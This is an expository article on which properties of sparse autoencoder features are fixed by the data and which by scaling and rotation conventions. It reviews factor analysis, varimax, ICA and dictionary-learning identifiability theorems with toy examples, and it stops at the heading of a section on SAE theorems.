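# Which properties of sparse autoencoder features are fixed by the data, and which by scaling and rotation conventions

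## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and when does data fix one of its properties?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, the host model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. The host model is usually a language model. At any point inside it, the activity is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. An SAE rewrites this vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers look at the inputs on which a direction appears, give it a label such as "text in French", and call the labelled direction a feature.

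Papers then report where features point, how strongly they fire, which matter most, and which resemble each other. Some of these properties follow from the activations. Others depend partly on the convention used to write the numbers down, just as the same temperature is 20 degrees in Celsius and 68 in Fahrenheit. Statisticians met this problem long before neural networks, in methods that explain measurements by hidden factors, and their vocabulary also applies here.

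### The residual stream, RMSNorm and the SAE

Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a running vector x of d numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer multiplies x by matrices of learned weights, computes an output from the result and adds that output back to x. After the last layer, a final matrix turns x into scores for the next token. Course notes from the Bau Lab credit the idea of the residual stream to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

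Layers do not usually take in x as it stands. A normalisation step comes first, and in many open models, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 among them, that step is RMSNorm. Zhang and Sennrich proposed it in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019):

RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i · x_i / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d)

The multipliers g_i are learned gains, one per coordinate. Doubling x doubles RMS(x), so the output stays the same. A layer after an RMSNorm step therefore receives the direction of x but not its length, although the length still affects how much adding that layer's output to x can change its direction.

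An SAE takes x from one chosen place, often the residual stream, and applies an encoder and then a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z has many more entries than x. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE on GPT-4 whose z has 16 million entries. Each entry z_i is the activation of one latent, a unit with its own encoder row (a row of W_enc) and decoder column d_i (a column of W_dec). The decoder columns form the dictionary. The code is the list of activations for one input, and its support is the set of latents with non-zero activation. Each latent adds its contribution, the vector z_i·d_i, to the reconstruction x̂. A latent is a part of the SAE, while a feature is the concept that people take the latent to stand for, and whether the two match has to be tested.

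Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and give a common training objective, which for a single input is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Which codes count as sparse depends on S and the activation function σ, and a toy example shows the differences.

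In a small example, the residual stream has two dimensions and the SAE has three latents, with decoder columns d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The input x = (1.2, 1.6) equals both 2·d3 and 1.2·d1 + 1.6·d2. If the encoder rows are copies of the decoder columns and the biases are zero, the three latents have pre-activations (values before σ) of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0.

ReLU replaces negative values with zero and passes the rest. Here it passes all three, so the reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2), twice the input. Encoder biases of −1.8 would set latents 1 and 2 to zero, but would also reduce the activation of latent 3 to 0.2, when the correct value is 2. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe this trade-off between false firing and underestimated size in *Jumping Ahead*. ReLU SAEs usually come with an L1 penalty, S(z) = |z_1| + |z_2| + …, which is 2 for the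 code that uses d3 and 2.8 for the code that uses d1 and d2. The penalty favours the sparser code but also shrinks it. With λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest when the activation of latent 3 is 1.8 instead of 2.

TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. With k = 1 it returns the code (0, 0, 2) and reconstructs x exactly. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold θ_i, leaves values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero. Thresholds of 1.8 produce the same code. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train JumpReLU with an L0 penalty, which counts active latents regardless of size.

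### Identifiability, symmetry, invariant, equivariant

Suppose someone draws a map of ten towns using only a table of the distances between them. The map will still match the table if they turn, slide or flip the sheet. The table fixes the towns' positions relative to one another, but not which town is furthest north. The terms needed here all apply to this map. In the formulas below, θ stands for a model's parameters, g for a change to them, G for a collection of such changes, f for the function the model computes, and q for a quantity that a reader might report.

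| Term | On the map | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Turning the sheet alters no distance | f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every x |
| Invariant | The distance between two towns | q(g·θ) = q(θ) |
| Equivariant | The arrow from one town to another, which turns with the sheet | q(g·θ) = g·q(θ) |
| Identifiable up to G | Town positions, apart from turning, sliding and flipping | if θ and θ′ predict the same data, then θ′ = g·θ for some g in G |

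The formula for a symmetry follows *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025). Plain identifiability means that G contains only the identity transformation, so unlimited data would determine the parameters completely.

Data fix a property when every parameter setting that fits unlimited data equally well gives the property the same value. An equivariant quantity fails this test as it stands, but two people can translate between their values once they agree on a convention or know which change separates their versions. The failure is more serious for quantities like "furthest north", because turning the map can change which town is the answer.

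For SAEs, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, turn the idea into a condition on two independent training runs with unlimited data from the same source. The SAE is nearly identifiable if some signed permutation Π, a reordering of latents with optional sign flips, satisfies

‖z(x) − Π z′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x, and ‖W_dec − W_dec′ Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

with small tolerances ε_z and ε_D. The sign flips belong to SAEs that permit negative activations, as theirs does; a ReLU latent cannot change sign. Rescaling is not among the allowed differences, so the definition makes sense only after both runs have adopted the same rule about length. It has the practical merit of needing no knowledge of the "true" features. Two runs could still agree on the same wrong answer, so agreement is a precondition for having found true features and does not prove it.

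### Three reasons why a property may be left open

An SAE can produce the same reconstructions with different parameters. For example, multiplying latent 3's encoder row, bias and threshold by 10 and dividing its decoder column by 10 raises the activation on x from 2 to 20 and shrinks the column to (0.06, 0.08), but the contribution remains (1.2, 1.6). Renumbering the latents also leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. An L1 penalty on the activations does change with rescaling, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that training could lower it indefinitely by shrinking activations and growing columns to match. SAE builders therefore either hold every decoder column to length 1 or penalise z_i·‖d_i‖, which rescaling does not affect. Such a rule is a scale convention, since it settles how the contribution's length is divided between activation and column. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues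 (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, treat z_i·‖d_i‖ as the activation, and after training they rewrite the SAE with unit-length columns and identical predictions.

TopK allows less freedom to rescale latents than ReLU or JumpReLU, because it compares latents with each other. Doubling latent 2's encoder row and halving its decoder column raises its pre-activation on x from 1.6 to 3.2. With k = 1, latent 2 now displaces latent 3, and the reconstruction becomes (0, 1.6). In general, rescaling preserves TopK reconstructions only if every latent is scaled by the same factor. By contrast, the decoder column of a dead latent, which never fires, can be anything without affecting any reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, and 7% in their largest SAE with them.

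The host model's activations and weights can also change without affecting its output. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) gives the simplest case. If the next step of a network computes Wh from an activation vector h, then replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, where D is any invertible matrix, leaves the output unchanged. But the feature direction d_i becomes D·d_i. Physicists call this kind of symmetry "gauge freedom". A transformer allows fewer such changes, because many matrices share the residual stream and RMSNorm is applied between them. Still, *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that one can rotate the whole residual stream without changing the output, provided the RMSNorm gains are first moved into neighbouring weights.

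In the toy example, a quarter turn sends (a, b) to (−b, a). The input becomes (−1.6, 1.2) and d3 becomes (−0.8, 0.6), so the input is still 2·d3. An SAE rotated with the host model returns the same code as before. Without that rotation, the SAE would generally return nonsense on the new activations. Sweeney (2026) makes the same point in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* about changes that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. The SAE has to be transformed with the model, and its activations and reconstruction loss then stay the same.

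Rival dictionaries are harder to deal with, because they need not be related by an exact change of parameters. If the features behind d1 and d2 always occur together in the proportion 3 to 4, the data are identical to data from a single feature along d3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always co-occur without further assumptions. A sparsity penalty would select d3 here, even though two features produced the data.

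Even when the dictionary is fixed, an input can have more than one code. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) quotes a classical guarantee that codes with at most m active latents are unique if the smallest set of linearly dependent columns has more than 2m members. In the toy dictionary that set has three members, so the guarantee covers codes with one active latent but not codes with two. For example, the input (1, 1) equals both d1 + d2 and 0.25·d1 + 1.25·d3. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some dictionaries, any sparse SAE encoder has an alternative that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different latents for some inputs.

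Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing just the random starting weights, and found that only 30% of features were shared. This does not by itself show that unlimited data would leave the choice of features open, because training may have stopped at different imperfect solutions.

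### Two meanings of "rotation"

"Rotation" refers to different operations in statistics and in research on transformers. Factor analysis, a method from psychology and statistics, models measurements as x = Λf plus noise, where f holds a few hidden factors and Λ holds their weights on each measurement. Let Q be any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, for which QQᵀ is the identity. Replacing Λ with ΛQ and f with Qᵀf mixes the hidden factors with one another but leaves the measurements unchanged, because ΛQQᵀf = Λf.

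In a transformer, the rotation acts on the observed space. An orthogonal matrix R changes the activation x to Rx and every decoder column d_i to R·d_i, but leaves the code unchanged. This changes the dictionary D to RD, whereas mixing factors changes it to DQ.

Sparsity bears on these two operations differently. Suppose the dictionary is (d1, d2) and the code is (1.2, 1.6), and let Q have columns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Then DQ contains d3 and a direction at right angles to it, and the new code is (2, 0). The new code describes the same input with one active factor instead of two, so a preference for sparse codes favors DQ for this input. Over many inputs, that preference may single out one dictionary, under conditions given in the recovery theorems for the successors of factor analysis. It could not do so if the inputs were evenly scattered, because no mixing would make the codes sparser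 overall.

If we rotate the observed space by R, and rotate the encoder and decoder to match, z does not change. The sparsity penalty depends only on z, so it stays the same, and so does the reconstruction error, because ‖Rx − Rx̂‖ = ‖x − x̂‖. The loss is therefore unchanged for any R and any amount of data. Sparsity can remove the freedom to mix factors, but it does not restrict rotations of the observed space.

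Zhao and colleagues describe a parallel to factor mixing inside ordinary networks. If a hidden layer is linear, any invertible matrix can mix its units and the next layer can undo the mixing. With ReLU units, the standard symmetries are only reordering and positive rescaling, apart from special cases such as a unit that never fires. The nonlinearity therefore fixes the axes of the hidden units but not those of the input space.

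A trained model comes with one particular set of coordinates, which may carry traces of training even where the model's function does not need them. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual residual-stream coordinates have special significance in practice, although theory suggests they should not. The paper tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which normalises its updates separately for each dimension.

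### Four properties to test

Claims about features mostly concern one of four properties. Direction is where a latent's decoder column points, here (0.6, 0.8) for latent 3. Magnitude is how strongly a latent fires, such as an activation of 2 on input x. Ranking orders latents by activation, length of contribution or attribution. Attribution estimates a latent's effect on some output by multiplying its contribution by the output's gradient. Comparison measures how similar features are, within one dictionary or across layers and models, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.6 for d1 and d3.

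A quantity may stay the same under one kind of change but not under another. For example, rescaling latent 3 leaves its contribution to x at (1.2, 1.6). Rotating the host model by a quarter turn changes that contribution to (−1.6, 1.2), and switching to an equally exact code that explains x with d1 and d2 reduces it to zero.

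## What do factor analysis, ICA and dictionary learning prove about recovering hidden factors?

An SAE must find hidden directions using only the activations they add up to. Psychologists faced a version of this problem in the 1930s in trying to infer mental abilities from test scores, and signal-processing researchers faced another in trying to separate the voices in a recording. Their theorems show when the data are enough to recover the hidden parts, which depends mostly on what one assumes about those parts.

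### Factor analysis with Gaussian factors

Suppose a class sits six exams, and two abilities, verbal and mathematical, explain why some marks rise and fall together. In the factor-analysis model, one student's marks, measured from the class average, are

x = Λf + ε

Here the factors f are the student's two abilities, and the noise ε covers whatever is peculiar to a single exam. The weights in Λ, which has a row for each exam and a column for each factor, are the loadings. In the textbook version the factors are independent Gaussian variables (they follow the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise is Gaussian too, independent of the factors, with a diagonal covariance matrix Ψ. Multiplying out gives the covariance of the marks:

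E[xxᵀ] = Λ E[ffᵀ] Λᵀ + E[εεᵀ] = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

The cross terms vanish because noise and factors are independent, and E[ffᵀ] is the identity matrix. Now suppose an orthogonal matrix Q mixes the factors, replacing Λ with ΛQ. Since (ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ, the covariance stays the same. Covariance fully determines a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so Λ and ΛQ give every possible set of marks the same probability, and data from more students would not help to choose between them. Statisticians call this rotational indeterminacy. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) points out that the mixed factors Qᵀf are also independent Gaussians with variance 1, so the distribution of the factors does not distinguish Λ from ΛQ either.

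If exam 1 has loadings (0.8, 0) and exam 2 has (0, 0.6), the first looks purely verbal and the second purely mathematical. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees turns these rows into about (0.57, −0.57) and (0.42, 0.42). Both exams now depend on both factors, and the model fits the data exactly as well as before.

The squared loadings of exam 1 add up to 0.64 before and after the mixing. This sum is the exam's communality, the part of its variance that the factors account for, and it appears on the diagonal of ΛΛᵀ. The subspace spanned by the columns of Λ is also unchanged, because the columns of ΛQ are combinations of the old ones. The individual loadings do change, so any name that a researcher gave to a factor based on them no longer applies.

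Even the communalities are fixed only if the data separate ΛΛᵀ from Ψ, which Moran and Aragam note requires further restrictions. With one factor and only two exams, each with variance 1, a covariance of 0.36 is consistent with loadings of 0.6 and 0.6, or 0.9 and 0.4. The communality of exam 1 would be 0.36 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. A third exam that also depends on the factor determines the communality, because the squared loading of exam 1 then equals c₁₂·c₁₃/c₂₃, where cᵢⱼ is the covariance of exams i and j.

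Real abilities are probably correlated, which makes the factors harder to recover. Louis Leon Thurstone, who developed factor analysis with several factors, saw no more reason to require mental traits to be uncorrelated than to require it of height and weight. But once factors may correlate freely, any invertible matrix can mix them. Cui and Xu (2026) point out in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* that a K × K invertible matrix has K² free numbers, so at least K² constraints are needed. Two factors therefore need at least four constraints if they may correlate, whereas a rotation of two uncorrelated factors has only one free angle.

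In 1956, Anderson and Rubin proposed a rule that Λ must be lower triangular with positive diagonal entries, so that exam 1 loads only on factor 1, exam 2 only on factors 1 and 2, and so on. A suitable rotation brings almost any loading matrix into this form. The rule therefore picks one solution from each family of equivalent ones, much as an SAE builder picks unit-length decoder columns, and no data could show it to be wrong. The drawback, as Moran and Aragam describe, is that the rule ties the first factor to whichever measurement comes first.

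An assumption about the world can also fix the rotation, but it may be false. Bing and colleagues (2020) assumed that each factor has at least two "anchor" measurements that depend on it alone. If that is true of a given set of exams, and some additional conditions hold, we can identify the anchor exams from the covariances, and the rotation is no longer free.

### Maxwell's theorem and varimax

Practitioners continued to rotate factors because it made them easier to interpret. From 1935, Thurstone looked for rotations that left as many entries of the loading matrix as possible at zero, which he called simple structure. In 1958, Henry Kaiser published varimax, a formula for choosing the rotation, and it became the most popular method. Textbooks recommended rotation while repeating the objection based on Gaussian models. In *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*,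 Rohe and Zeng (2020) argue that this objection does not apply when the factors are not Gaussian.

Their starting point is a theorem that James Clerk Maxwell published in 1860. If several random variables are independent, and their joint distribution looks the same after every rotation, then they are Gaussian. For two variables with smooth densities the proof is short. Independence makes the joint density a product p(x)·q(y), while symmetry makes it a function of x² + y² alone. Taking logarithms gives

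log p(x) + log q(y) = h(x² + y²)

Only a linear h splits into one part for x and another for y, so log p(x) is a constant minus a multiple of x², which makes p a bell curve. If independent factors have any other distribution, the data therefore contain some information about their orientation. This information is not in the covariance, so one has to look at higher moments.

A factor that is zero 90% of the time and otherwise equals √10 or −√10 with equal probability has variance 0.1 × 10 = 1 and fourth moment 0.1 × 100 = 10. Its kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, is 10. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3, so the factor's excess kurtosis is 7. Mixing two independent factors of this kind, s₁ and s₂, by 45 degrees gives u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. The fourth moment of u is (10 + 10 + 6)/4 = 6.5, where the 6 comes from the term 6·E[s₁²]·E[s₂²].

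| | s₁ and s₂ | u and v |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation between them | 0 | 0 |
| Excess kurtosis of each | 7 | 3.5 |
| Share of the time each is non-zero | 10% | 18.5% |

An analyst cannot tell the pairs apart from their variances and correlations alone, but their fourth moments and sparsity differ widely. When only one of the original factors is active, which happens 18% of the time, both u and v are non-zero.

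Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, give the general formula. If independent factors with variance 1 and kurtosis κ are mixed with weights a₁, …, a_k whose squares add up to 1, the fourth moment of the mix is

3 + (κ − 3)(a₁⁴ + … + a_k⁴)

The sum of fourth powers reaches its maximum of 1 only when one weight is 1 or −1 and the rest are zero. So if κ is above 3, the fourth moment is largest when the mix contains just one factor. If κ is below 3, as it is for a flat distribution, the fourth moment is largest for the most even mix.

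Varimax also uses fourth powers. Analysts usually begin with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the low-dimensional subspace that captures most of the variance, and then choose the rotation that maximises the spread of the squared component scores. With PCA scores, this amounts to maximising the sum of their fourth powers. Rohe and Zeng prove that the true factors maximise the expected value of this sum, and that every other maximiser differs from them only in order and sign. They first show that, in the limit, the principal components are the true factors, centred, scaled to variance 1 and rotated by an unknown matrix. The fourth-power argument then implies that varimax undoes this rotation.

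They assume that observations are independent draws from one distribution, that the factors are independent of one another, and that every factor has kurtosis above 3 (a leptokurtic, or heavy-tailed, distribution). They also set each factor's variance to 1, which loses no generality because the rest of the model can be rescaled to compensate.

Sufficiently sparse factors meet the condition on kurtosis. Rohe and Zeng prove that any non-constant variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time is leptokurtic. In the simplest case, where the mean is zero, a variable that is non-zero a fraction p of the time has a kurtosis of at least 1/p, because all its variance comes from those occasions. The factor in the example has p = 0.1 and a kurtosis of exactly 10, the minimum. Thurstone's preference for zeros worked because he was checking, without the probability theory, a condition under which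 the data fix the rotation.

Rohe and Zeng illustrate this with 300,000 *New York Times* articles and a table recording which of 102,660 words each contains. Plotting pairs of principal components shows streaks of articles radiating from the origin at odd angles. After varimax rotation, the streaks lie along the axes. Thurstone recommended the same plots as a check, and warned that a round cloud "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". Streaks are good evidence against a Gaussian distribution, but weaker evidence that the factors are independent, which the theorem also requires.

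Recovering more factors takes more data. Han and Zhang studied a simplified case with no measurement noise and found that varimax needs on the order of k² observations to recover k factors, up to logarithmic terms, and almost certainly fails with far fewer. That is roughly a million observations for 1,000 factors, and more as the kurtosis approaches 3.

### Independent component analysis

Varimax requires heavy tails, but independent component analysis (ICA) requires only that the hidden variables are independent and that at most one of them is Gaussian. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces the method with an example of two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, so x = As, where x holds the recordings, s holds the voices (the sources) and the mixing matrix A holds the weights. Both s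 and A are unknown.

Pierre Comon published the central theorem of ICA in 1994. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, state it for x = As, where A is an invertible matrix and the sources s are independent and non-constant. The distribution of x determines A, up to the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

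Hyvärinen and Oja illustrate this with two independent sources, each spread evenly over an interval, that together fill a square. Mixing them with a matrix whose columns are (2, 2) and (3, 1) turns the square into a parallelogram with edges along those columns, so the mixing directions can be read from its shape. Two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance form a round cloud. An orthogonal mixing matrix leaves the cloud round, so its shape gives no information about the mixing directions.

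The proof uses a result that Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich found separately in 1953, which says that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Suppose that a rival explanation x = Br also has independent sources. Then each rival source is a weighted sum of the original ones. A non-Gaussian source cannot appear in two of these sums, because the sums are independent. If only one source is Gaussian, it cannot appear in two of them either, because it would be the only source they share and would make them correlated. So each original source appears in exactly one rival source. Because the matrices are invertible, no two original sources appear in the same rival source, so the rival sources are the original ones, reordered and rescaled.

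The data don't determine the scale, sign or order of the sources, so the theorem cannot recover them. Multiplying a source by a nonzero constant and dividing its column of A by the same constant leaves the data unchanged, so the source's variance is arbitrary. A latent's activation and decoder column can be rescaled in the same way. Multiplying both the source and its column by −1 also leaves the data unchanged, and in one of Hyvärinen and Oja's examples the recovered waveforms are upside down. The order is arbitrary because the sources' contributions can be summed in any order. The usual convention is to set every source's variance to 1 and let the columns of A carry the scale, which still leaves the sign undetermined.

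Principal components have a natural order because PCA defines each one as the direction of largest variance remaining after the earlier ones. Independent components have no such order, since their variances are all 1 by convention. One could instead rank them by the variance of their contributions to x, which does not change when a source and its column are rescaled against each other, but that ranking depends on the units of measurement. If the columns are (3, 0) and (0, 2), the first source contributes more. If the second measurement is recorded in units ten times smaller, its column becomes (0, 20) and the second source contributes more, although ICA finds the same two sources. Rankings of SAE latents raise a similar question.

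Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, also observe that independent components need not have a meaningful order. They propose arranging components by the dependence that remains between them, since in practice the estimated "independent" components are often not independent at all. This arrangement is useful for display, but the remaining dependence suggests that the theorem's main assumption often fails on real data.

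The mixing must also be linear. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) reviews why independence is too weak to recover the sources without that restriction. Suppose there are two measurements. Replacing the first with its percentile, and the second with its percentile among cases with the same value of the first, gives two independent, uniformly distributed results whatever the original sources were. Yet in general each result still mixes the true sources. An SAE decoder is linear, so the linear theorems are the relevant ones if the host model adds features together. If the model combines them another way, these theorems give no guarantee.

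### More sources than measurements

Comon's theorem does not cover SAEs, which have many more latents than the activation vector has entries. ICA with more sources than measurements is called overcomplete. Wang and Seigal note that in this case the directions in A can still be recoverable, but the values of the sources no longer are. The equation x = As has more unknowns than equations, so even perfect knowledge of A leaves many possible s for each x.

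If no source is Gaussian, the directions are identifiable as long as no two columns of A are parallel, even if three columns lie in one plane. With two Gaussian sources, recovery is impossible, as before. Wang and Seigal settle the remaining case, with exactly one Gaussian source. The mixing matrix A is then identifiable if and only if no weighted sum of the matrices a_j·a_jᵀ, one for each column a_j, equals b·bᵀ for any direction b that is not parallel to a column.

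A Gaussian source affects only the covariance of x, so the higher moments carry no information about its column of the mixing matrix. The non-Gaussian sources already fix the other columns. Another direction b for the Gaussian source must therefore produce the same covariance as the true one, though the variances of the other sources can change to compensate. This is possible only if b·bᵀ is a weighted sum of the matrices a_j·a_jᵀ, where the a_j are the columns of the mixing matrix.

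Wang and Seigal give an example with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). For b = (1, 2),

b·bᵀ = −a₁·a₁ᵀ + 2·a₂·a₂ᵀ + 2·a₃·a₃ᵀ

so the condition fails. They then construct two sets of independent sources, each with one Gaussian member, that produce identical data. In one set the Gaussian source points along (1, 1), and in the other it points along (1, 2).

A typical matrix with I measurements is identifiable if there are at most I(I − 1)/2 sources. Two small cases above this limit also work (two sources with two measurements, and four sources with three measurements). Otherwise, with one source more than the limit, the outcome depends on I and sometimes on the particular matrix, and with more than one extra source, recovery always fails. For 4,096 measurements the limit is 8,386,560 sources, so the number of directions is a less serious obstacle than one might expect. Losing the source values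 would be a bigger problem for SAE users, because they interpret individual activations.

### Dictionary learning and the spark condition

Dictionary learning, also called sparse coding, recovers the values as well. It assumes that only a few hidden parts are active at a time, instead of assuming independence. The model is x = Az, where the dictionary A has n rows and m columns, m may be larger than n, and each code z is k-sparse, meaning it has at most k non-zero entries. This is close to the model behind a TopK SAE, but it allows any method of computing the code.

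Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the spark condition makes the dictionary unique, given enough suitable samples. The condition requires that if Az = Az′ and both codes are k-sparse, then z = z′. It holds when every set of 2k columns of the dictionary A is linearly independent. The spark of a matrix is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. The same condition is the classical guarantee that codes are unique when the dictionary is already known.

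Their theorem says that there is a set of k-sparse codes z₁, …, z_N such that, for any A satisfying the spark condition, the data Az₁, …, Az_N have only one sparse explanation. If some other matrix B with m columns reproduces the data exactly using k-sparse codes z₁′, …, z_N′, then

A = BPC and z_i′ = PCz_i for every i

where P reorders the columns and C is a diagonal matrix of non-zero scale factors. The theorem does not require B to satisfy the spark condition, nor does it require the active parts to be independent.

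The proof is short for k = 1, where each input activates only one direction. With the toy SAE's three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the data lie on three lines through the origin. Another dictionary with three columns and one active column per input must cover all three lines, and each column can cover only one. It therefore has exactly one column along each line, and only the columns' order, length and sign can differ.

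For larger k the data lie on subspaces instead of lines, one for each set of k columns. Hillar and Sommer take enough samples from each subspace that, by the pigeonhole principle, at least k of them must be combinations of the same k columns in any rival dictionary. If those samples are in general position, they span the subspace, so those k columns of the rival dictionary must span it too. Single columns can then be identified from where the subspaces intersect. For example, the plane spanned by columns 1 and 2 meets the plane spanned by columns 1 and 3 in a line, which gives the direction of column 1. The hard part of the proof is a lemma about matrices, which shows that matching all the subspaces forces the columns to match.

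The number of samples in the theorem is k times the square of the number of possible supports. With 100 columns and k = 3, there are 161,700 supports, which means about 78 billion samples. If the values of the codes are random, Hillar and Sommer need only k + 1 samples per support, or 646,800 in total. But even one sample per support is infeasible for SAEs, because 131,000 latents with 32 active at a time have more than 10¹²⁸ possible supports.

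These sample counts are sufficient but may be far larger than necessary. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) shows that much smaller counts suffice for dictionaries with no more columns than dimensions. If a fixed proportion of each code is zero, the number of samples needs to grow only in proportion to the number of columns, provided that the samples are well spread over the subspaces. The spread can determine whether the dictionary is unique. In three dimensions with k = 2, nine samples can be placed on three planes, three on each, so that two different dictionaries explain them equally well. This counterexample disproved an earlier published theorem. When the nine samples are instead divided four, three and two, only one dictionary explains them. These results do not extend to dictionaries with more columns than dimensions, such as those SAEs learn.

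Hillar and Sommer report an experiment that shows what the theorem does and does not fix. Researchers trained sparse coding on small patches of natural photographs, which is known to produce a dictionary of short, oriented stripes. They also trained it on the same kind of patches after a random matrix had compressed them to half their size. The dictionary's columns changed with the coordinates, as they do when the observed space is rotated, and the second dictionary looked like noise. But its codes matched those from the original patches up to order and scale, and correlating these codes with the uncompressed images recovered the stripes.

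### Noisy data and the wrong number of columns

No SAE reconstructs its inputs exactly, so a theorem about exact reconstruction is of limited use by itself. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the result to noisy data. If a dictionary B has as many columns as A and reconstructs every noiseless sample Az_i to within a small enough distance ε using k-sparse codes, then the columns of B can be reordered and rescaled so that each lies within c·ε of the corresponding column of A. The constant c depends on A and on the codes. The codes satisfy a similar bound, under a slightly stricter limit on ε.

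The proof follows the exact case, with approximate equality in place of equality. Enough samples with the same support again share a single rival support, so the two subspaces nearly coincide. A more robust version of the matrix lemma then shows that the columns nearly match too.

How small ε has to be depends on the dictionary, and closely related features are the hardest to recover. If two columns are almost parallel, replacing both with one column halfway between them adds little error, so a theorem can guarantee recovery of both only if ε is smaller than that error. Garfinkle and Hillar's limit on ε includes a factor that shrinks as two columns get closer to parallel. For columns of length 1, this factor is 0.71 when they are all at right angles and at most 0.07 when some pair has a cosine of 0.99.

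Garfinkle and Hillar also relax the requirement that every support appear in the data. Their result holds if the supports containing any given column have only that column in common, and each column appears in equally many supports. With 100 columns and k = 3, one can arrange the columns in a circle and use only the 100 sets of three neighbours, which reduces the total to about 32 million samples. If two features always occur together, every support that contains one contains the other, so the condition fails, as the earlier example of features in the fixed proportion 3 to 4 would suggest.

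Nobody knows in advance how many features a host model has, so the number of columns in an SAE is a guess. If the guess is too low, the theorem implies that the dictionary cannot fit the data within the permitted error. If it is too high, the theorem can still guarantee that the dictionary recovers some of the true columns. In the circular arrangement, an alternative dictionary with 110 columns must contain at least 80 of the 100 true ones, up to the error bound. With 149 columns the guarantee covers only two, and with 150 it covers none. These are worst cases, and a real dictionary may recover many more.

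Deciding whether a given matrix satisfies the spark condition is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Garfinkle and Hillar show that almost every matrix with at least 2k rows satisfies it, in the sense that a matrix with random entries fails with probability zero. But the directions in a host model come from training, not chance, and a matrix can satisfy the condition so narrowly that the permitted error is useless. The theorems also concern dictionaries that already fit the data with sparse codes, and do not guarantee that training will find one. Researchers have therefore proved separate theorems for SAEs and run experiments that train them repeatedly.

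### What each theory recovers

"Scale" in the last column includes sign.

| Theory | Main assumptions | What the data determine | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | Linear model; independent Gaussian factors; noise variances separable from the factors | Subspace of the loadings; communalities | Any rotation or reflection of the factors, hence individual loadings |
| PCA with varimax (Rohe and Zeng) | Linear model; independent factors, each with kurtosis above 3 | Individual factors | Order and sign, once variances are set to 1 |
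| ICA (Comon) | Linear, invertible mixing without noise; independent sources, at most one Gaussian | Mixing directions and sources | Order and scale |
| Overcomplete ICA (Wang and Seigal) | Independent sources, at most one Gaussian; no parallel columns; if one source is Gaussian, no extra b·bᵀ among the weighted sums | Mixing directions | Order and scale; the source values for each input |
| Dictionary learning, exact (Hillar and Sommer) | k-sparse codes; spark condition; enough varied samples; known number of columns | Dictionary and codes | Order and scale |
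| Dictionary learning, noisy (Garfinkle and Hillar) | As in the exact case, with small error and fewer supports; the number of columns may be somewhat too high | Dictionary and codes, within a bound proportional to the error; only some columns if the dictionary is too large | Order and scale; differences smaller than the bound; surplus columns |

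## Do sparse autoencoders recover the same features each time?

Theorems about SAEs account for the encoder, which has to compute each code in one step, while the theorems of dictionary learning leave it out. To see what training finds, researchers also train the same SAE several times from different random starting weights, or seeds, and check how many latents recur across runs.

### Theorems about SAEs

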